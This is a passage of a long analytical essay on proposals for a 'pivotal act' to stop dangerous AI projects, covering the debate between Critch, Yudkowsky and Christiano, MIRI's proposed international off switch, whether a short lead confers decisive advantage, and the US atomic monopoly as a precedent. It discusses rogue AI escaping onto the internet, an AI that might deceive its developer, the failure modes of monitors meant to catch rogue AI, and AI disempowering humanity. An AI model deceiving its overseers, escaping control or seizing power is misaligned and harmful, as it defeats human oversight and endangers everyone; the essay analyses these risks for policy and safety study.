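Much of this harm occurs whether or not the company ever gets the chance to act. As an invented example, suppose it has a 5% chance of getting far enough ahead to act, and a successful act would reduce the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points. The plan then reduces the risk by two points on average. If frightened competitors cut corners and add three points, the plan makes everyone less safe. It therefore isn't enough to ask what would happen if the act succeeded.

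Critch also found a gap in the usual argument for such a plan, which he had heard from dozens of people. Its premises are that AGI could kill everyone, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. Its conclusion is that the first group should destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts the premises, except that he would say "the world allows" instead of "the group allows", but he doesn't think the conclusion follows.

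This small change matters a lot because the conclusion follows only if nobody but the first group can stop the other projects. Critch argues that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities long before it has AGI. It can demonstrate them to influential people who had not believed in the danger, and those people can help bring in regulation.

He does think humanity should be able to shut down AI hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AI has escaped onto the internet or a country is building one recklessly. But he objects to AI companies planning to build that capability themselves. The company would be relying on its own AI, which might be deceiving it, to invade other people's property. Its competitors, fearing for their work and even their physical safety, would race harder.

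Yudkowsky and others replied that demonstrations often fail to move governments. Scientists had shown for years that they could make viruses more dangerous, but in 2022 the world had still not banned this work, known as gain-of-function research. AI has much more money behind it. This is good evidence that showing officials something frightening is not enough, but it does little to show whether a secret attack would go better.

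Critch's critics made a stronger point when they said he lists the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing its chance of success with that of a joint effort. One critic thought aiming to act alone made success several orders of magnitude more likely, which would outweigh all the drawbacks Critch lists. But the critic gave no calculation, and his estimate depends on how easily a small team could defeat or evade the world's governments.

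A milder proposal is that nobody should found a company to perform a pivotal act, but that a good developer who happens to be in a position to perform one should do it. Critch's answer to similar arguments was that somebody must first prepare the tools and find people willing to use them, and that others will notice these preparations.

### Acts and processes

Critch still wanted a large change, but his second essay separates the result, which he calls a pivotal outcome, from the number of parties that bring it about. His example is a much more secure internet with devices that can physically shut down equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed their own parts of it.

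He argues that a process is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once. People could discover a fault in one country's system before others copied it. He also thinks it is easier, since nobody would have to hide a plan to transform the world or recruit people willing to carry one out. He admits that coordinating many parties is usually harder than acting alone, and he does not predict that humanity will succeed.

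Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He suggested that the answer was a global dictatorship, and said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such things are.

Yudkowsky is right that force does not disappear when many governments share it. But it matters who uses it. A country that objects to a system run by thirty governments can negotiate with them and perhaps change the rules, whereas it can't negotiate with a company's machines after a surprise attack. Yudkowsky's demand for detail also applies to his own act, which he hasn't named, so nobody can compare it with Critch's proposal.

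Either approach would have trouble telling a rogue AI from an ordinary program, a problem that commenters on Critch's second essay discussed at length. A monitor that acts on weak evidence will shut down innocent users, while one that requires strong evidence may miss a rogue AI. If its owners never update it, new kinds of AI will get past it, but every update gives an attacker another way to compromise it. If monitors checked a million computing jobs a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, they would cut off ten innocent users every day. A joint programme could start with human reviewers and fix such errors over several years, but a team that depended on surprise would have to get the system right before anyone else had seen it.

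Another defender of pivotal acts worried that Critch was making the subject shameful. He argued that if there were a 10% chance that only a single decisive act could prevent extinction, refusing even to study such acts would mean giving up on survival in those cases. He wanted experts to analyse the options openly and at length, and to choose a process if that turned out to be best. He preferred an act less destructive than melting GPUs, such as running thousands of copies of the best thinkers at high speed to monitor AI projects and intervene only where necessary.

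Analyzing pivotal acts openly seems compatible with most of what Critch wanted, since he mainly objected to a company spending years intending to carry one out. It is less compatible with carrying out an act that depends on surprise.

The same defender also objected to calling a process "safer". Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, he pointed out, the US Food and Drug Administration banned testing, which reduced the risk of harm from the tests themselves but did much more harm by preventing testing. Similarly, a careful AI project that waits for committees might cause no disaster itself but leave a careless project free to cause one. He would welcome measures to slow the whole field down, but he didn't want to slow the most careful group once it was building its AGI, because the delay would leave it less time for safety checks.

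The delay is a real drawback of involving more people, but it counts against consultation only if the project really is the careful one. A group that is wrong about its own AI would benefit from the delay he wants to avoid.

Another commenter objected that searching for one decisive event leads people to overlook gradual improvements, such as a programme with a good chance of making 20% of AI developers take safety seriously each year. If the programme succeeded every year with a fifth of the developers who were still careless, an initial 20 would fall to about seven after five years and two after ten. This would be an excellent result if the risk falls with the number of careless developers, or if the careful ones can contain the rest, but nearly worthless if a single careless developer is enough to destroy the world. Much of the disagreement over pivotal acts is about which of these is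 true.

### Christiano's disagreement

Two days after Critch's second essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He called the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided, even though he thought AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He also thought governments might respond in totally unproductive ways, and the response to COVID-19 had made him less hopeful that people would rise to the challenge.

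Christiano thinks that aligned AI can greatly reduce the danger without performing a pivotal act. It can speed up alignment research and help demonstrate convincingly what unaligned AI might do. It can also use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, if aligned systems have already secured most vulnerable computer networks and taken most of the easy profits, a rogue AI will find it harder to acquire machines and money.

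Christiano expects them to be possible because he expects AI to improve gradually. He argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. But gradual progress can still be fast. He thinks AI could easily go from doing a tiny part of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years, which might leave alignment researchers little time to use the help.

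Christiano also objected to the amount of power involved. Many of the acts that Yudkowsky discussed would require a company to gain a decisive strategic advantage and then use it for something modest, such as restricting access to powerful computers. A company with that much power could also dictate a new world order. States would see the company as a threat to their existence, and Christiano says they would be right. A promise to use the power for only one purpose would not reassure them much, because nobody could enforce it.

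Christiano thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be for a company to take over the world in secret, and how strongly and effectively governments would respond. Persuading states to restrict powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano thought ordinary political influence had a much better chance of working than the extremely low chance Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving. Preferring the pivotal act would require extreme confidence about how politics will go, and he didn't think Yudkowsky knew enough about government to be that confident.

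This comparison is hard to answer because a political campaign can fail and leave people free to try something else, while a failed pivotal act might kill everyone. However, Christiano's own list is less complete than it looks. More research and better defences would lower the risk from each new project, but he does not show that this would be enough if careless developers kept building stronger systems.

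### MIRI's turn to an international halt

*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* draws a different conclusion from the same debate and recommends global regulation of hardware and data. The leading laboratories apparently don't intend to perform a pivotal act, so even if one of them builds an aligned AGI, somebody else can still build an unaligned one, and the risk of extinction remains. The essay goes too far in saying that an aligned AGI would not reduce the risk at all, since Christiano describes several ways in which it could. But a company that hopes to align its own AI does still need to explain what will happen to everyone else's.

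MIRI's researchers now propose an international agreement to fill that gap. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say the institute changed its focus in mid-2023, several months before it told the public. They want governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments would later use it to halt development of the most advanced AI until experts had good reason to think it could resume safely.

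According to *The Problem*, an off switch would involve tracking the relevant chips and restricting advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored, secure locations. Governments would also have to agree in advance on who could order a shutdown and how. They could use the same arrangements in smaller emergencies, for instance if malfunctioning AIs flooded the internet with traffic.

The main reason for the change is that MIRI's researchers no longer expect anyone to align a superintelligence in time. *The Problem* estimates that the work could easily take several generations of researchers. It also doubts that a well-funded crash programme would help, because very few people can recognise a good solution, and whoever ran the programme would have to tell them apart from the many others with strong incentives to oversell their ideas. If nobody can align the system, it makes no difference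 whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship builds it first. In this view, the builder could not control the system well enough to use it for a pivotal act.

An argument against attempting a pivotal act follows from *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky argues that the act would need a powerful AI. If that is true and nobody can align a powerful AI, no developer can safely perform the act.

Barnett and Scher also consider a version in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development worldwide. The project would have to keep its lead, avoid a war and keep its AI under control. It would then have to turn better AI into a decisive advantage over other countries without letting a few insiders seize power at home. They judge this unacceptably dangerous. Their two other scenarios are light regulation, much as today, and a standoff in which countries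 slow each other down by threatening sabotage. They rate the four as follows:

| Scenario | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Two researchers made the ratings using their own judgement, assuming that each scenario comes about. A halt that works might well be the safest of the four, but it needs the most cooperation. *The Problem* says rules in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough.

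MIRI's position is now fairly close to Critch's view that humanity should be able to shut down dangerous AI, but that companies should not do it. The shared off switch could still be very coercive, since it would have to apply to countries that wanted to continue developing AI. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that it would be difficult to create and would delay the benefits of AI. They also call it an incomplete strategy, because a halt gives researchers time to learn how to build advanced AI safely but does not guarantee success.

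## Whether a lead gives enough power for long enough

Premise 2 of the argument for moving first is that one developer can gain enough power to stop every careless project. A developer with a lead of a few months would have to use it to gain power over companies and states that have far more money and people, including some states with nuclear weapons. It would then have to keep that power until the danger had passed.

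### How much advantage is decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient for the leading project or state to "achieve complete world domination". Under this definition, a project that could take over the world has the advantage even if it refuses to do so.

Later writers have changed the standard. *Demonstrating Restraint* requires the leader to be able to get its way across all levers of power indefinitely. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the standard depends on the period, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might be useless today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because the winner may also have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

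*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses a lower standard. It considers whether China would be "near-totally disempowered", meaning that the Communist Party had lost power or that China was no longer a great power. The United States could disempower China in this sense without being able to rule the rest of the world.

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a test closer to what premise 2 requires. The leader must be able, and plausibly willing, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own. On this test, a disease that would kill 99% of humanity might give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy, which would not plausibly be willing to use it.

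A developer that acts pre-emptively has to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere and survive the response. This takes slightly less power than world domination, because the developer does not have to govern anybody. In practice the difference may be small. Christiano objected that a company with that much power could also dictate a new world order.

### Turning weeks into a ratio

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one 12 weeks behind the other, and capability on this path doubles at regular intervals. The leader is then ahead by the number of doublings that fit into 12 weeks. If capability doubles every 16 weeks, that is 0.75 doublings, or a factor of about 1.7. If it doubles every two weeks, that is six doublings, or a factor of 64.

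The main reason to think that a short lead could be decisive is that AI may rapidly improve itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that if this happens, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because those months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Amadori and colleagues cite this argument as part of what they call the dominance doctrine. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. He wants democracies to keep a "healthy lead", partly to give them some margin for error during a dangerous period.

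But the calculation assumes that the follower stays 12 weeks behind while everything speeds up. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made a similar assumption in 2019 and later called it a big mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he says he had confused a lead in time with a lead in ideas. He compares two developers that share none of their discoveries to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As the cars accelerate, the distance between them (the lead in ideas) grows, but they stay three seconds apart (the lead in time). If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, it is as if most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars. The leader may still gain a little distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

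The same thing can happen in the 12-week example. Suppose the leader starts 1.7 times ahead, and shared research speeds up both developers equally without changing that ratio. The table compares this with the case where the leader keeps its full 12-week lead.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage if it stays 12 weeks ahead | Time lead if it stays 1.7 times ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 16 weeks | 1.7 times | 12 weeks |
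| 8 weeks | 2.8 times | 6 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 8 times | 3 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 64 times | 1.5 weeks |

So fast progress alone does not produce a factor of 64. The follower also has to be unable to benefit from whatever is speeding up the leader. This could happen if the leader's AI does most of the research and the leader keeps the results secret. Kokotajlo still thought a single corporation would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also pointed out that a company might not have to fight a government, because it could take one over with better lobbying and activism and "maybe some skullduggery".

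### Whether any single step is enough

Even a factor of 64 may be too small. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that it is far from obvious that AI will ever reach a level of capability at which it dominates everything weaker, including AI from the level just before it, as people who want to race seem to expect. Very advanced AI might easily defeat a competitor with today's systems but not one that is only slightly behind. If capability levels were numbered, a developer might need to reach level 30 while its competitors were still at level 15.

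If each level were one doubling, a gap of 15 levels would take 30 weeks to open at two weeks per doubling, and 240 weeks at 16 weeks per doubling. Nobody knows how large the gap would have to be. Aschenbrenner's claim holds only if progress is very fast and the gap needed is small enough, so evidence of fast progress alone would not be enough to establish it.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also argue that a decisive military advantage would require an extremely rapid leap in capability, because other states could match gradual improvement with their own projects or interfere before it was complete. But a developer is most likely to lose control of its AI when progress is rapid. If capability doubled every two weeks, the developer's staff would have only two weeks to understand each system before the next one arrived. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if the AI escapes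 control, no human group has a decisive advantage, however far ahead its system is.

This is a serious problem for premise 2, because the speed that makes a short lead valuable also makes it harder for the developer to know whether its system is safe.

### Copying and theft

Followers learn from leaders, which is often cheaper than rediscovering everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. This can close part of the gap without any hacking.

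A leader that stops improving its AI, perhaps to use all its machines for an attack, gives its followers time to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the gap in capability from the time a follower would need to close it. In this model, followers progress through their own research and by copying, and they copy less as they get closer because there is less left to learn. For example, a follower 100 points behind might initially gain 16.7 points a month, 13.3 from copying and 3.3 from its own research. At that speed it would catch up in six months, but copying adds only 6.7 points a month once half the gap is closed, so catching a leader that has stopped takes about 12 months in total.

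The follower also takes twelve months to catch up in Gan's main scenario, which he fitted to assumptions about leads and catch-up times from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The follower gets 81% of its initial progress from copying. The catch-up time falls if both sides pause but continue to add computers. A follower that resumed work in secret would need 8.6 months after a one-year pause and 5.7 months after a two-year pause, even though the gap in capability had not changed. A follower that starts six months behind with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. These results show that being "six months ahead" can give a developer that has to stop and act very different amounts of time, but they depend on assumed inputs and do not predict how long a real lead would last.

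Theft could end a lead suddenly. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who steals the file and has enough computers can run the same system, however far behind they were. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale for the security of AI companies, where level 5 would stop the best-resourced state hackers. Most experts put the companies at level 2 or 3, and a few months of fixes are very unlikely to get them to level 4 or 5. AI might improve their defences, but it will also help attackers.

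Kokotajlo first thought that secrets would be easier to keep during rapid AI progress than during the Industrial Revolution, when competitors had decades to steal from a whole economy. A reader of his correction similarly argued that if research speeds up tenfold and spying doesn't, a company can accumulate many more secrets before anybody steals them. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would be enough. The speedup probably helps less against theft of a model's weights, because one theft can take everything that went into the model.

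### Factories, tests and soldiers

An advantage in thinking is also less useful when most of the work is physical. Suppose a new weapon normally takes 50 weeks to design and another 50 to build and test. AI that designs it 64 times faster would cut the design time to less than a week, but the project would still take about 51 weeks. A developer with a 12-week lead would lose its lead long before the weapon was ready.

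The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even if an AI had a brilliant idea for drone swarms, somebody would still have to set up factories and production processes. The armed forces would also have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones, and many of these depend on people who disagree or have private information.

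Cyberattacks like the one in the opening example avoid most of these delays because they might not need new factories or soldiers. But the victims could ask for help from their governments, which can use physical force.

### Nuclear retaliation

Several of the states that a pre-emptive developer might have to overpower could destroy its country's major cities with nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to change this. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy or disable almost every nuclear weapon before it could be used, or build a nearly perfect defence. It would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at the same time, and it could never rehearse the whole operation. Defenders could add decoys and, if they feared a missile shield, hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle small ones into the attacker's country.

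Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy by comparison. Its nuclear weapons still make it fairly safe from invasion, and American superiority has not persuaded its government to give them up. He concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a state take territory from a nuclear-armed opponent.

Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear deterrents, because superintelligence would bring better sensors and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe worries that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers, and note that a state that feared a disarming strike might become quick to attack in a crisis, even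 if its fear were mistaken.

A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much depends on this disagreement. For a nuclear first strike to be worthwhile, the prize must be worth at least the sum of the strike's cost and the expected damage from retaliation, divided by the chance of success. Suppose the strike costs almost nothing and retaliation after a failed strike would do 1,000 units of damage. The prize must then be worth about 111 units if the chance of success is 90%, and 9,000 if it is 10%. The model then treats aligned AGI as a case in which the winner dominates everybody else in every field, so the loser cannot retaliate and the threat of retaliation no longer deters a first move. Fearon disputes that assumption, which the calculation cannot test.

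Fearon's argument is probably weakest on how quickly countries could respond. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the United States formally began building the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, plans to finish it in 2031, and expects to use the class until late in the century. If AI discovered a reliable way to track submarines, a new fleet would arrive far too late. Decoys and smuggled weapons might be quicker, though, and the attacker would still have to be almost certain that none of the old weapons worked. Fearon also concedes that he has no good answer to an AI that can brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders.

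A plan to disable AI data centres does not have to begin by disarming nuclear powers, because the victims might decide that a small enough attack was not worth a nuclear war. But the developer would be relying on them to decide that, even though they might believe that losing their AI projects meant permanent subjection.

### How far apart developers are now

Public leads in late 2026 are short. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its general index and second to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on its index of coding agents. These rankings show that no company was ahead in everything, but they don't measure leads in months.

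Evaluators have measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measures the gap on a general capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis's index, and its tracker put the best open model 3.4 months behind in June 2026. The gap on that index has ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months.

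The measured lead depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on the public ones, but eight to ten months behind on the private ones, whose questions are secret. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private benchmarks may be a better guide. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which would matter most for an attack on data centres.

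If capability doubled every 16 weeks, a four-month lead would make the leader about twice as capable as the best open model, and a lead of six to seven months would make it three to four times as capable. Neither lead seems likely to be enough to overpower the whole world. A follower half a year behind can still do considerable damage. Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

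Edwards and Emberson warn that companies do not always release their best models, so the real gap between closed and open systems is probably larger than the measured one. It is harder to judge how far one company's unreleased models are ahead of another's. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses independently, which suggests that neither was far ahead in that field, but outsiders cannot be sure without the dates of discovery. A developer considering a pre-emptive attack would have even less reliable information about competitors that were trying to hide their progress.

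### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. It tested its first in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the next month. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949.

For much of this time, the American arsenal was tiny. The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine by the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 by the middle of 1948. A team of specialists took about two days to assemble each one, and in 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry one. President Truman was shocked in April 1947 to learn how few bombs there were. The stockpile grew to about 170 in 1949 and about 300 in 1950, when the Soviet Union had roughly five. So the American ability to devastate the Soviet Union grew fastest just as the monopoly ended.

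American officials also disagreed about how long their lead would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project that built the bomb, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium ore. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's leading scientific advisers, were much closer when they warned in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable.

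Espionage helped the Soviet Union catch up. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed on details of the Nagasaki bomb, and Soviet scientists closely copied the design for their first test. This saved them time, but they still needed years of industrial work to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to end its nuclear monopoly by agreement. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, an expert on public power projects, proposed an international authority that would own or control all the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added automatic punishments for violations and insisted that no country could veto them in the Security Council. Under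 his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones once the system was working.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and arrange controls afterwards. The Soviet Union would also keep its veto. On 30 December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan had no practical effect without Soviet agreement.

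Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have to accept inspectors and give up its secret project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have to destroy its bombs before it had any way to check what Soviet scientists were doing. Truman told Baruch not to throw away the American "gun" until he was sure that nobody else could arm. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and probably did not want to stop it. A fairer timetable might have made agreement more likely, but Stalin would still have wanted a bomb.

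### Proposals to use the monopoly

Some people wanted to use force before the monopoly ended. In January 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country outside a firm alliance possess atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's ability to make them before it became a threat. This closely resembles a plan to shut down rival AI projects. Winston Churchill, then out of office, suggested in 1948 that the West threaten to destroy Soviet cities unless Soviet forces withdrew from Berlin and eastern Germany.

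Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, hoped that the threat of war would lead to a world government. In an article in October 1945, he proposed that the United States lead an alliance and invite the Soviet Union to join. He argued that war would be justified if the Soviet Union still refused after time to consider. After he gave a talk at Westminster School in November 1948, newspapers reported that he had called for an immediate attack. Russell denied this and said he had wanted the West to threaten war so that it would not have to fight one.

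His private letters make that defence less convincing. In May 1948 he wrote that the Soviet Union would probably not give way and that war would be worthwhile even if it devastated western Europe. In the early 1950s he denied ever having supported preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he admitted that he had favoured it if the Soviet Union kept rejecting the Baruch Plan. He said he had forgotten his earlier view. Russell's admirers can fairly say that he never proposed an unprovoked attack without an ultimatum, but he acknowledged in the interview that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

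The evidence about John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design the Nagasaki bomb, is weaker. He is famous for saying that if people wanted to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if they wanted to do it today at five o'clock, he would ask why not at one. The quotation is second-hand, from an article *Life* published shortly after his death in 1957. The article dates the remark to 1950, and if that is right, he made it after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. He did tell a Senate committee in 1955 that he was more militaristic than most people, and friends remembered him as a supporter of preventive war. This makes the quotation believable, but it doesn't show what he advised anyone to do between 1945 and 1949.

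### Why the government declined

The US government had practical reasons not to attack. In May 1949 a group of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that it would kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry, but they did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender. The attack might make the population more determined to fight, and the Soviet army could still overrun much of western Europe. The United States had sent most of its wartime soldiers home.

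The Soviet Union had also recently survived a German invasion that took a large part of its territory and killed over 20 million people. Someone who thinks the bomb gave America a decisive advantage could answer that America might have kept attacking as it built more weapons. But that would have been a long war, and it would probably have ruined the European countries America wanted to protect.

Moral and political objections mattered too. When the Secretary of the Navy and an Air Force general publicly supported preventive war in 1950, the government disowned the secretary's remarks and removed the general from his command. That September, Truman called such a war a weapon of dictators. Later in the 1950s, the United States still had far better means of delivering nuclear weapons, and several senior officers favoured a first strike. President Eisenhower objected that there were not enough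 bulldozers to clear the bodies off the streets. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* reports that the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise.

Threats did not achieve much either. The American atomic monopoly did not stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin that June. The United States sent bombers to Britain during the blockade, but they could not carry atomic bombs, and West Berlin survived mostly because of an airlift of food and coal. The monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack on western Europe, which is hard to prove, but it did not let the United States dictate to all other countries.

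### How far the comparison applies to AI

The case is good evidence that the only owner of a technology may not have enough of it to control the world. An AI company could likewise own the first superhuman system but lack the computers to run many copies, or lack any safe way to use it against a government. The wide range of official estimates also suggests that a plan is risky if it depends on the developer knowing exactly how far behind its rivals are.

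AI could give its first owner a larger advantage than the atomic bomb gave the United States, because AI can help build its successor, while a bomb could not help design or make other bombs. If AI research became almost fully automated, the leader might gain more in the last few months of its lead than the United States did in its four years as the only nuclear power. An attack on data centres could also kill few or no people, so leaders who would never have bombed Moscow might be willing to order one.

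A stolen AI model could be useful within days to anyone with the right computers, whereas Soviet scientists with a stolen bomb design still had to build an industry to produce the bomb. The United States also had an army, allies and a recognised government when it alone had the bomb. A company that tried to use its AI in the same way would start with none of these, and its own government would be best placed to stop it.

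## How rivals respond when they expect the move

A developer with enough power to shut down every other project may still fail if others expect the move. Premise 3 is that rivals will not detect or block it. Rivals who expect it can cut their own safety work to gain that power first, or attack while the leader is still vulnerable.

### Cutting safety to keep up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the first response. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster.

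A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins with a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, the first team receives 1 minus its "enmity". At an enmity of 0, it doesn't care which team succeeds, and at 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and µ and enmity both equal 1, each team has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01, which increases its expected utility by 0.01 times its safety level. The extra risk matters only if the team wins, which happens half the time, so it reduces expected utility by 0.005. Each team therefore gains by cutting safety until its level falls to 0.5. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so the extra risk from the same cut reduces expected utility by only 0.002,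 and every team lowers its safety to 0.2.

The safety level in this case is µ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. A larger µ raises the safety level because skill at building AI then matters more than skipping precautions.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, again up to 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team could overtake only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, which would give it an average payoff slightly below 0.3. It doesn't try, because letting the leader win gives it 0.3 (0.6 times 0.5). If enmity were 1, the leader would have to halve its safety to stay ahead.

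These are the chances of disaster from the model's formulas when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and so will a leader that knows somebody is close behind. If teams do know their own capabilities, sharing them can lower or raise the risk. Openness is safer than private knowledge in the table's rows with an enmity of 0.5, but private knowledge is safer for two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2 (33% against 42%). Adding teams can also lower the risk in one special case. If each team knows only its own capability, µ is 5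 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took more risks.

The result about enmity matters most for a pre-emptive strategy. Critch argued that intending to shut everyone else down does harm by frightening them, and the model gives one way this could happen. A team that expects the winner to destroy its work has little reason to be glad that another team's AI is safe. In the first column, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk with two teams from zero to 50%.

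These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and should not be read as forecasts. The model assumes that only the first AI matters, that all teams are equally hostile, and that they settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its safety level alone. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, but some safety work makes AI more useful and would not make a team lose the race. Teams in the model can compete only by going faster, whereas real rivals can also sabotage the leader.

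### Attacking before the balance shifts

Political scientists call an attack on a rival that is about to become stronger a preventive attack. It is puzzling that rational states ever launch one, since war harms both sides and they could avoid that harm by agreeing on a deal. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gave two main explanations. States may have private information about their strength and good reasons to lie about it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to war, but one will later have a reason to break it and nobody can enforce it.

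For example, two states might be dividing a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war keeps the prize from then on. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war now but only 10% in the second period, and fighting reduces its payoff by 0.2.

- Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 to the declining state.
- Peace is worth at most 1.0. The rising state can give it the whole prize in the first period, worth 1. In the second period a war would be worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the declining state will accept nothing rather than fight, and the rising state will give it nothing.

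So the declining state attacks, even though both states would be better off if the rising state gave up the whole first prize and 40% of the second. The declining state would then get 1.4, and the rising state would get 0.6, compared with 0.4 from a war that cost it the same amount. The deal fails because the rising state can't commit in advance to sharing the second prize.

Neither state has misunderstood the other. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once it is weaker, even if it does not expect anyone to attack it later.

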